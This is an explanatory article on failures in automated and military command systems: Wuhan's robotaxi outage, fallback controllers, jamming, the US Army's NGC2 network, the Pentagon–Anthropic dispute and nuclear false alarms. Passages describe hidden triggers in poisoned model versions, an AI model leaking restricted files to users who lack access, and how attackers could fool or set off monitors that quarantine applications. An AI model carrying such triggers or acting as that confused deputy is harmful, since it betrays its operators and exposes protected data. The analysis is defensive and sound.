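On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on a flyover while lorries sped past on both sides, and could not get through on the emergency button. The car eventually drove itself to the roadside. Police reported no injuries.

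The police preliminarily blamed a "system failure" without specifying what failed, and two more specific accounts conflict. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped as a precaution, but names no source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop in order to collect data.

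Neither account is established. China halted new permits for driverless cars after the incident, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Apollo Go's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, but in September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause or what repairs it had made.

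The two explanations would call for different repairs. If the cars lost their link, they needed a better fallback. A draft Chinese safety standard described by 凤凰网科技 would require the car's own system to choose a reasonable action when communications or remote help fail. If engineers ordered the stop, the cars received a valid command over a working link, so no fallback would have started. Baidu would then need to limit who can stop cars and how many they can stop at once, because otherwise anyone who stole an engineer's access could also stop the fleet.

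### A simple controller that takes over

Local fallback is what an executor does by itself when its centre sends no usable answer. It has to be simple enough for engineers to trust in conditions they have rarely seen. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for this called Simplex. The machine normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. Its backup is a simpler controller that performs less well but whose behaviour engineers can prove. A switch gives control to the backup before the machine leaves the safe region, the set of conditions from which the backup can still prevent harm. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose modern flight-control program had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

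Engineers can calculate the boundary for a car approaching a stopped lorry at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). The complex controller is a neural network, and the simple one can only brake, slowing the car at 5 metres per second squared. The switch checks the distance every tenth of a second and the brakes take another three tenths to act, so the total delay is 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates the car at 2.5 metres per second squared throughout the delay, and the car covers 6.2 metres and reaches 16 metres per second.

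The distance needed to brake from speed v at a deceleration b is v²/2b, which here is 16²/(2 × 5), or 25.6 metres, and adding the 6.2 metres gives 31.8. The network can therefore control the car without restriction while the lorry is more than about 32 metres away, and the switch brakes the car at any shorter distance. This works even if the network is faulty or hijacked, provided that it cannot interfere with the switch or the brakes. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the boundary moves to about 57 metres, so a boundary calculated for dry roads would be too short in the rain.

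Simplex does not protect against false sensor data that reaches both controllers. If a reading puts the lorry at 80 metres when it is really at 20, the switch will leave the network in control.

A car at a dark junction could use the same principle with a time limit. If no answer arrived within 20 seconds, a simple verified program would drive the car across if its own sensors showed the junction clear, and otherwise move it out of the lane and park it. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can already drive on and pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. But in San Francisco, many cars probably still had a connection when no remote staff were free to answer. A fallback that starts only when the connection fails would not start in this case, just as a standby that checks only the heartbeat would not take over from a hijacked coordinator that was still sending one.

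The local rules should also apply to the answers that cars do receive. The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### When stopping is the hazard

A driverless car that can't continue its trip should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car usually pulls over to the side of the road, but it may stop in its lane if it can't find or reach a better place.

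This definition applies to each car separately. If a city lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, a car that blocks it for five minutes holds up 50. At seven metres each, they form a queue 350 metres long, which will usually reach back through the previous junction and block the cross traffic. A thousand such stops at once could block most routes through a city, including the ones that recovery crews need. If ten crews each moved three cars an hour, clearing a thousand would take about 33 hours.

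Stopped robotaxis also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Waymo now sorts operational problems by priority, which can put a car blocking an ambulance ahead of one parked safely but does not shorten the queue.

A fleet therefore needs its own minimal risk condition, such as a limit on how many cars can be stopped in traffic lanes in any district. Once the number approached that limit, the operator would stop sending cars into the district. Each car would also need stored maps of places to park, since it may not be able to download them during the emergency.

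### Which orders outlive the connection

An ambulance or a drone that loses contact with command has to act on its last order, which may be out of date. Andreas Hellander heads Scaleout, which sells software for such systems. In TechRadar's *'Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity'*, he says a drone that loses its link should follow a failsafe approved in advance. Depending on the mission, it may continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. He also says that targeting based on partial or outdated information is risky. This is a supplier's description of good design and includes no test results.

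One way to prevent action on stale orders is to give each order an expiry time. How long an order should last depends partly on how fast the facts behind it change. Suppose a drone is ordered to strike a lorry that can travel at 10 metres per second and whose position is known to within 50 metres. If the drone can reliably search only a 300-metre radius, the lorry may be outside it after 25 seconds. An order to strike a bridge also needs an expiry time, even though the bridge will not move, because by the next day there may be a ceasefire or refugees on the bridge.

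The table gives an illustrative set of rules for an ambulance service and a drone unit.

| Last order before contact was lost | How long it stays valid | What the crew or drone may decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Take this patient to hospital | Until completed | The route, or a nearer hospital if the patient gets worse |
| Wait at the north station | 30 minutes | To return to base afterwards, or help someone who approaches the crew |
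| Survey this road | Until the battery reaches its reserve | The flight path and an early return |
| Strike this lorry | 25 seconds | To call off the strike, but not to choose another target |
| Stay out of this area | Until command lifts the order | Nothing, except to leave the area |

In this scheme, permission to do something dangerous expires automatically, but a prohibition lasts until someone lifts it. If prohibitions also expired, an enemy could end a ban on strikes near a hospital by jamming the radio until the ban ran out.

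Expiry also solves a problem with fencing, which is that command cannot tell an out-of-contact vehicle to ignore a replaced coordinator. If the old coordinator's orders last ten minutes at most, the new one can wait ten minutes and then reassign the vehicle's tasks without risking a conflict. A shorter limit would reduce the wait, but vehicles with poor reception would run out of valid orders more often.

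The time limit on an order works only if an attacker can't change the clock. If the vehicle took its time from satellites, a false signal could set the clock back and keep an old order valid. It is safer to use an internal timer to measure the time since the order arrived, and to number orders so that the vehicle can reject any that an attacker records and resends.

### Cutting the link on purpose

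An attacker can jam a radio link to force vehicles or weapons into their fallback mode. This closely resembles a downgrade attack in computer security, in which someone blocks a strong form of encryption so that two computers settle for a weaker one.

Designers may underestimate this threat because they expect the fallback to run rarely. Suppose a fleet has ten times as many accidents per hour in fallback as in normal operation. If the link is down by chance 0.1 percent of the time, the fallback raises the overall accident rate by about 0.9 percent, which an operator might accept. If an attacker keeps the link down half the time, the overall rate is 5.5 times the rate in normal operation.

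What the attacker gains depends on the fallback. If robotaxis stop in their lanes, he can block a city without breaking into a single car. If they carry on with their last task, he has prevented the centre from recalling them, which may be more useful to him when the task rests on false information. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because they could still reach the forces preparing for it. If the radio had been jammed, those forces might have carried out an order with no expiry time even after everyone at headquarters knew it was wrong.

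Requiring a final confirmation just before the boarding would prevent this, but would also let anyone with a jammer stop a justified boarding. That risk seems acceptable when the target is a cargo ship, since aircraft can follow it until the link returns. It is harder to accept for a unit under attack, so armed forces usually allow self-defence without new orders.

Losing contact should never give a machine additional powers. If a drone could choose its own targets only when it was cut off, jamming would remove human control over its strikes. A commander impatient with approvals would also have a reason to switch off the radio. Hellander similarly distinguishes working without a connection, which he considers a matter of resilience, from working without human authority, which he considers a policy, legal and ethical decision.

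A second link on different equipment and frequencies makes it harder for an attacker to force vehicles into fallback, unless both links depend on the same outside supplier. The centre may also be able to recognise the attack, because forty ambulances that fall silent in the same district within a minute probably have a common cause, while a single silent one may be in a tunnel. The centre can't warn vehicles it has lost contact with, so they must already carry instructions for this case.

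Vehicles should leave fallback only after receiving a new order with a valid signature, because a link that seems to have returned may be a false one offered by the attacker. The attacker also decides how long the jamming lasts, so a drone that holds its position until contact returns may run out of power first. Its instructions therefore need to end in a state it can maintain indefinitely. For example, it could fly to a preselected site and land while it still has enough battery to get there.

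## The US Army's NGC2 network: access control and dependence on suppliers

A valid signature on an order shows which account or machine sent it, but not whether the account's owner was the person using it or had the right to give that order. The US Army ran into this problem with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to connect the separate systems its units use to exchange data. In September 2025, an Army official warned that any user of the prototype could open everything on it and that nobody could see what users did. A year later, the Army was extending NGC2 to whole corps, with a single company leading work on the network's foundation.

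### What NGC2 connects

NGC2 links sensors, weapons, vehicles and command posts. *5 Major Developments in the Army's Next Generation Command and Control* (Host, 2026) describes it as four layers. The transport layer moves data, for example by radio or satellite. The infrastructure layer consists of the computers that store and process the data, and the data layer puts it into a common form. Soldiers use the data through the application layer, for tasks such as tracking friendly forces or planning artillery fire. According to *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025), the data ranges from sensor readings to supply reports, and the users range from a corps headquarters down to a company.

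If a drone detects an enemy vehicle, the data layer passes the vehicle's position to a map application, where an officer sees it. A fire-control application suggests a howitzer battery, the officer approves, and the order goes out over the same network. A false entry or a stolen account could therefore lead to live fire. Anduril, the defence company that leads the work, reports that soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the prototype in a 2025 exercise.

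NGC2 uses AI models in its data layer and applications. Anduril's Lattice software connects the data, the applications and the models (Bennet, 2026, *Anduril, Palantir Help US Army Achieve Data Baseline For NGC2 Modernization*). Palantir's Foundry holds the data in the cloud, and Raft's software converts data between formats and keeps a register of data and services. In published descriptions, the models sort and analyse data for commanders, who still make the decisions. Coordination is therefore shared among officers, applications and models, which all depend on the same data layer.

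### The memo of September 2025 and the replies

Anduril won a $99.6 million contract for the prototype in July 2025 and said a version was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, set out its security problems in an internal memo, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* describes. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of their actions. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

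Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, reports that Chiulli also complained of a rush to add capabilities without real oversight. The Army already required the missing protections elsewhere. In a memo that May, Garciga (2025), the Army's chief information officer, had listed access control and audit among 58 critical security controls. An earlier memo, U.S. Army (2025), required an independent assessment of how each system's developers secure their software, and a written justification for any exception.

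The Army and both companies played down the findings. Garciga, Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reported on 2 October that the Army had done this with the developer. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

These replies don't contradict the memo. Palantir's reply covers only its own product, and a network can give every user access to everything even if each product in it is sound. Anduril has a fair point that reviewers are supposed to find faults in a prototype. But less than four weeks passed between the memo and the report that the Army had dealt with the risks. That is enough time to restrict accounts and switch on logging. It seems short for assessing more than 600 flaws in three applications, unless the Army removed the applications.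 None of the replies included a new risk rating.

### From prototype to fielding

For most of the following year, Anduril and Lockheed Martin tested parallel versions of NGC2 with two infantry divisions, the 4th in Colorado and the 25th in Hawaii. In an exercise in late 2025, the 4th Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 22 June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Lockheed Martin still leads the work at the 25th Division but now installs Anduril's data layer there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

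A large test in the Mojave Desert followed in July. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that soldiers found live position tracking and some AI-backed applications useful, but officials said that some systems, which they did not name, would not go forward. In *Army leaders*, an official U.S. Army article about the test, leaders called NGC2 ready to scale and argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than moving too fast.

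The Army then awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps in the Pacific. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) also reports that equipment had performed poorly in the desert heat and soldiers had cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. In October, nine other companies received $93.6 million to build applications that will run on the common data layer, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

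Army officials described their security process to reporters at the July test. NGC2 by then had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences over the past year. These checks address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. The officials said much less about who can see what, or about how completely the network now records users' actions.

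### What one stolen account can reach

Authentication checks who is using an account, for example with a password, a card or a key stored in the device. An early version of the NGC2 tablet made soldiers type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. This is probably safer, because people who struggle to log in tend to share accounts or leave devices unlocked. But anyone who picks up a logged-in tablet has its owner's access until the session ends. Designers can reduce this danger by making users prove their identity again before a serious action, such as approving a strike.

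Authorisation is the separate decision about what the authenticated user may do. Suppose a network has 5,000 accounts and an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing any given account in a month. If the thefts are independent, the chance that he steals at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If every account can open every file, the attacker has a 39 percent chance each month of gaining access to every file. For a file that only 20 accounts can open, the chance is 0.2 percent. The danger of open access therefore grows with every user the Army adds, and the Army is now expanding the network from divisions to corps.

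The same applies to orders. A supply sergeant's account needs to read fuel levels and request deliveries. Someone who steals it can send fuel to the wrong place, but can't fire a howitzer if the fire-control service checks every request and rejects those from supply accounts. If the service also requires different accounts to propose and approve a fire mission, an attacker has to steal one of each. The service must make these checks itself, because an attacker can alter the application on a captured tablet.

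Checking every request is central to the security model called zero trust. Finch, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, defines it as a model in which no user, device or part of the network is trusted by default. Finch works for a company that sells such technology, but the definition is standard. The 2025 prototype did nearly the opposite, since a successful login gave a user access to everything.

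An AI model whose account can read all the data can undo careful authorisation, because a private can ask it to summarise a report he isn't allowed to open. The data layer should therefore limit the model to the rights of the person asking, as well as to the least privilege it needs as an agent. Summaries also have to inherit the restrictions on their source documents, or people who aren't allowed to open those documents could read their secrets in paraphrase.

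Strict authorisation can also lead to deaths. If an officer is wounded, a deputy may need the officer's powers within seconds but may be out of contact with whoever normally grants them. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records and often solve it with emergency access, which opens the record immediately but alerts a supervisor and logs the access. An army could do the same for most functions, though it might not want to for the release of weapons.

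### Why a hijack cannot be investigated without logs

An artillery battery could receive an order to leave its position, move, and learn an hour later that nobody at headquarters meant it to go. At least four causes would produce the same order. The table shows what a good log would contain in each case.

| Cause | What the log would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used an officer's account | A login from an unfamiliar device or place | Cancel the account's keys |
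| A bad application sent the order | No user action before the order | Remove the application |
| False data misled an AI model | The report that the model read before recommending the move | Correct the data and warn others who used it |
| The officer made a mistake | A normal login and a normal approval | Correct the order |

Without the log, investigators have only the order and people's memories. They can't tell which repair is needed, so they must either try every repair or leave the cause in place. They also can't tell what else an intruder did. If the intruder had access for three weeks, they have to assume that he read every file the account could open, which in the 2025 prototype meant all files, and that any order from that period might be false.

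An AI-coordinated system's log has to include logins, which version of the model ran, what it read, what it recommended and who approved the result. Investigators need these details because asking the model the same question again may produce a different answer. The log must also be easy to search, unlike the one in the British flight-planning failure.

An intruder will try to erase his traces, so the log should be tamper-evident, meaning that any change to it shows. One common method uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data that changes completely if the data changes at all. The fingerprint of each entry is calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

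hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the intruder alters entry 400, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. If he controls the machine that holds the log, he can recalculate them all to hide the change. To prevent this, the machine regularly sends its latest fingerprint to another unit. If it does so every minute, he can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without being caught. A vehicle that loses its link can't send fingerprints, so he can rewrite everything logged there since the last one was sent.

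Tamper-evident logs don't stop false orders or show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. They also create a new target, because a complete record of who ordered what is valuable to an enemy. The Army would need to restrict read access to the logs at least as tightly as access to the data itself.

### What code review can catch

A code scanner searches a program for known patterns of error, such as failing to check the length of an input, and lists the outside components that have published flaws. The 200 or more flaws in each of Chiulli's three applications required assessment because many may have been harmless in that setting. But a single flaw can be enough for an attacker, especially where each application can reach all the data.

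Scanners are much worse at finding deliberate sabotage. A line that sends a copy of every position report to an extra address looks like ordinary networking code. A human reviewer may notice it, but few armies have enough reviewers to read 40 applications after every update. Authorisation therefore has to limit applications as well as people. If the data layer gives a weather application only weather data, a function hidden in that application can't reveal where the tanks are. The network should also install only files the reviewers have signed, so that soldiers run the same version that passed review.

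Monitoring can catch some of what the review misses. During recent testing of NGC2, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found.

Automatic quarantine limits damage quickly, but it will sometimes remove a healthy application. If each of 40 applications sets off a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, the network will quarantine a healthy one about every 25 days. An attacker who learns what triggers an alarm could set one off during a battle to disable the fire-control application. The Army could let the tools isolate a weather application immediately, but require a person's decision or a ready replacement before they cut off an application that troops under fire depend on.

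### When the supplier's service fails

These controls limit what users and applications can do. They do little about a supplier whose product everything else depends on.

On 24 July 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed in many countries for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed a failure of the internal software services that run the core network. Ukraine's forces rely heavily on Starlink, and Robert Brovdi, who commands their drone units, wrote that it was down along the entire front. He said units had carried out missions without video feeds and called for more varied means of communication.

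Nobody is known to have attacked Starlink that evening. Having thousands of satellites did not prevent the outage because they all depended on the same central software, much as the two British flight-planning machines did. Ukrainian engineers could not repair that software or return to an older version because it ran on SpaceX's equipment. The reported damage was limited to one evening of poorer reconnaissance and communication, but Ukraine could not control how long the outage lasted. Frontline troops would be unable to tell an accidental outage from one ordered by a supplier, at least for the first few hours.

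How much power a supplier has depends largely on whose computers run the product. The table gives typical cases.

| What the supplier provides | Can the supplier stop it at once? | Can the supplier change it in use? | The customer's main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite link | Yes | Yes | A second link that units practise with |
| A model on the supplier's own computers | Yes | Yes | Another model ready to run |
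| A model copied to the customer's computers | No | Only by delivering a new version | Testing each version and keeping the old one |
| Software that updates automatically | Sometimes | Yes | Holding back updates until testers approve them |

### Could Anthropic alter or withdraw Claude?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about which of these cases applied to Claude. Anthropic would not drop its contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and did not accept that a supplier should have a veto. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different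 court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) records Anthropic's testimony that, after handing the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model or see what users ask. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. The disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The government offered no evidence against this account.

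The government's argument also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might be corrupted. The judge found Claude no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings and saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage it. She ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

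The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. This designation rests on a broader law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts.

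The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling completely validated its position, and Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings disagree more about the law and the government's motives than about the technology. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery by the time of the second ruling. Both courts accepted that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior before delivering it, but they drew opposite conclusions from that.

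For an engineer, this means the danger arises when the supplier delivers a new version, rather than during battle. Testing should reveal refusals, since they appear when testers try the tasks the military needs. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, as Hu and colleagues showed. The government's worry about a poisoned version is therefore technically sound, but it applies to every supplier of such models, and to an intruder or a dishonest employee at any of them. The appeals court's reading makes sense in one respect, because a refusal in combat does the same harm whatever the supplier intended. But if the law covers everyone who can update a product, it does little to help the Pentagon choose between suppliers.

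Anthropic can't switch the model off, but a cloud company that runs it may be able to. The customer can also withdraw it. In March, the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days. Units that had come to rely on Claude faced losing it, and a second supplier would have helped them as much as it would have if Anthropic had cut them off.

### One common platform or several

A common platform has clear security advantages. The Army can set access rules once, collect all logs in one format and fix a flaw everywhere with a single update. If each of 40 applications had its own accounts, administrators would have to cancel a captured soldier's access 40 times, and would probably miss some. Engineers would also have to secure the connections between separate platforms.

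The drawback of a shared platform is that one flaw or one supplier can affect every unit that uses it. Suppose ten divisions share a platform that has a 10 percent chance each year of being disabled by an attack. On average, one division a year loses its network, but in any given year either all ten lose it or none do. Now suppose two independent platforms serve five divisions each, with the same 10 percent risk. The average is still one division a year, but the chance of losing all ten falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the chance of losing at least five rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

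Each of two platforms may be less safe than a single one would be, because the people who look for flaws are divided between them. If that raises each platform's risk to 15 percent, the average loss rises to 1.5 divisions a year and the chance of losing at least five rises to about 28 percent, but the chance of losing all ten is still only about 2 percent. Splitting the network is therefore worthwhile for an army that could keep fighting with half its divisions connected but not with none. The calculation assumes that the platforms don't share a cloud provider, login service or AI model, which is hard to ensure even with two suppliers.

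The Army has chosen something in between. It requires an open architecture, so that any company can supply later upgrades, and it buys applications from many vendors. Anduril itself says that no single company should control every element of the Army's command system. But all the new applications will run on the data layer that Anduril leads, so using varied applications won't help if that layer fails or someone corrupts it.

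An open architecture makes the data layer replaceable in principle, but replacement takes time. After the June decision, Anduril began to install its layer at the 25th Division and hoped to finish by the end of 2026. That schedule allowed up to six months for one division, in peacetime and with help from the company Anduril was displacing. The Army could not expect to switch faster in a war if the outgoing supplier objected. To make a credible threat to change suppliers, the Army would need its own copy of the data, control of the login keys and a second company that had already run the layer in an exercise.

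The faults described in the 2025 memo support the Atlantic Council's view that military AI brings no new kind of vulnerability, only larger consequences. Open access, missing logs and unreviewed code have been problems in computer networks for decades. A model that reveals a secret report to a private is another confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. AI makes open access more dangerous, because someone who steals an account with access to everything can have the model search the files for him.

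The think tank also considers people the most vulnerable part of such systems, partly because attackers can trick them into giving away their access. It advises NATO to keep rehearsed secondary systems for sending information instead of making a digital copy of every procedure. Some soldiers in the Mojave already had something close to such a backup, because they kept maps on whiteboards while they learned to use the tablets. Others temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 when their connections failed. Once everyone is used to the tablets, the Army will have to make units practise with the whiteboards.

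## Safeguards from nuclear command and the proposal to use them for AI-run forces

Nuclear-armed states have worked for decades to make weapons respond only to the right people. Their warning computers have also failed in ways that resemble the failures at NATS and Cloudflare. In October 2026, Stefan Torges of the research organisation Forethought proposed adapting nuclear command safeguards to AI-run forces. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how some of those safeguards performed.

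### Test data on the live screens in 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The system automatically sent the warning to other command centres. In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report of the episode for President Carter. Satellites that detect missile launches were working normally but showed nothing to match the display, and radars found no missiles. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, noticed the contradictions within a minute, and participants in a conference call judged the warning false in under six minutes.

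Ten fighters took off during the alarm. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The screens were showing a test scenario. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because test software had "inexplicably" reached the live display. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The cause might have been a person, a computer or both.

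NORAD banned unannounced connections between the test computer and the live system, then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The separate centre was a good repair for an unexplained fault, because test data can't reach a live system that isn't connected to the test computer.

### A faulty chip in 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a chip in the machine that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

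Early on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to everyone else. Its own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack, as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains.

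Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that officers at all the command centres concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not match any pattern an attack would produce, and the centres' screens showed conflicting information.

Even so, it took 33 minutes to end the alert, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, finds that NORAD had given an "all clear" after about three minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer still called two conferences, the second at a level that brings in senior commanders. The senators thought he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The reconstruction finds that explanation too generous and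 argues that a human in the loop guarantees little when people follow checklists. The officers could read the sensors themselves but still gave weight to a screen showing random numbers.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. A software trap meant to stop the false warnings failed, the warnings went out again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

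In a much-repeated story about these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at 3 am that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling the president when he heard in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

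NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, the kind of backup NATS lacked in 2023. It removed the missile count from its line-check messages, added a program to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending. SAC's duty officer, who had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors first under most conditions.

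### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The US warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Engineers call this dual phenomenology. Because the satellites and radars work on different physical principles, as the navigation sensors do, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

The senators' figures show why one kind of sensor is not enough. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD and the other centres held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or roughly one every four days. Suppose the radars also produced one false report a month, and a report counted as confirmation only if it came within ten minutes of the first detection. The chance of a false radar report in any given ten-minute period would be about 1 in 4,300. If the errors were independent, a false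 confirmation would occur about once in 44 years.

This benefit disappears if both kinds of data pass through one machine and commanders see only its output. The false numbers of June 1980 arose after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data. The command centres could recognise them as false because the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to each centre. Other radars, including those that track land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD, so SAC could check a report of land-based missiles directly against the satellites but not against those radars.

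Confirmation also takes time. Radars may detect a missile several minutes after the satellites do. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine may take much less. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against plans to launch US missiles quickly on electronic warning, because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019).

### Two people, coded locks and a conflict of aims

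Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each person must know enough to recognise a wrong action by the other. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

A coded lock, or permissive action link, prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code that higher command controls. Without the code, neither a thief nor a crew acting on its own can use the weapon. Some locks disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

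These safeguards make unauthorised use harder, but each can also block a genuine order. Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. US doctrine requires command to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Most of these requirements are meant to ensure that an order gets through. Britain chose not to fit its missile submarines with locks that need a code from shore, because an attack might kill everyone who holds the code.

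Adding a third officer can ease the conflict. Suppose each officer would approve a wrong order 1 percent of the time and fail to approve a right one 5 percent of the time, perhaps because he was dead or out of contact.

| Rule | A wrong order gets approval | A right order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.7% |

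Requiring two of three officers to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. However, the calculation assumes that their errors are independent, and a single bomb could kill all three.

In the United States, these rules bind everyone below the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Launch officers check that an order is genuine but have no say in whether it is wise.

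### What is lost when subordinates can't refuse

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) begins with how an army turns an order into action. If a commander orders the capture of an island, officers at each level break the order into smaller ones, until somebody steers a particular ship to a particular place. This works because subordinates usually obey. But they can also question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is clearly unlawful. A corrupt or deceived commander therefore does not automatically control every subordinate.

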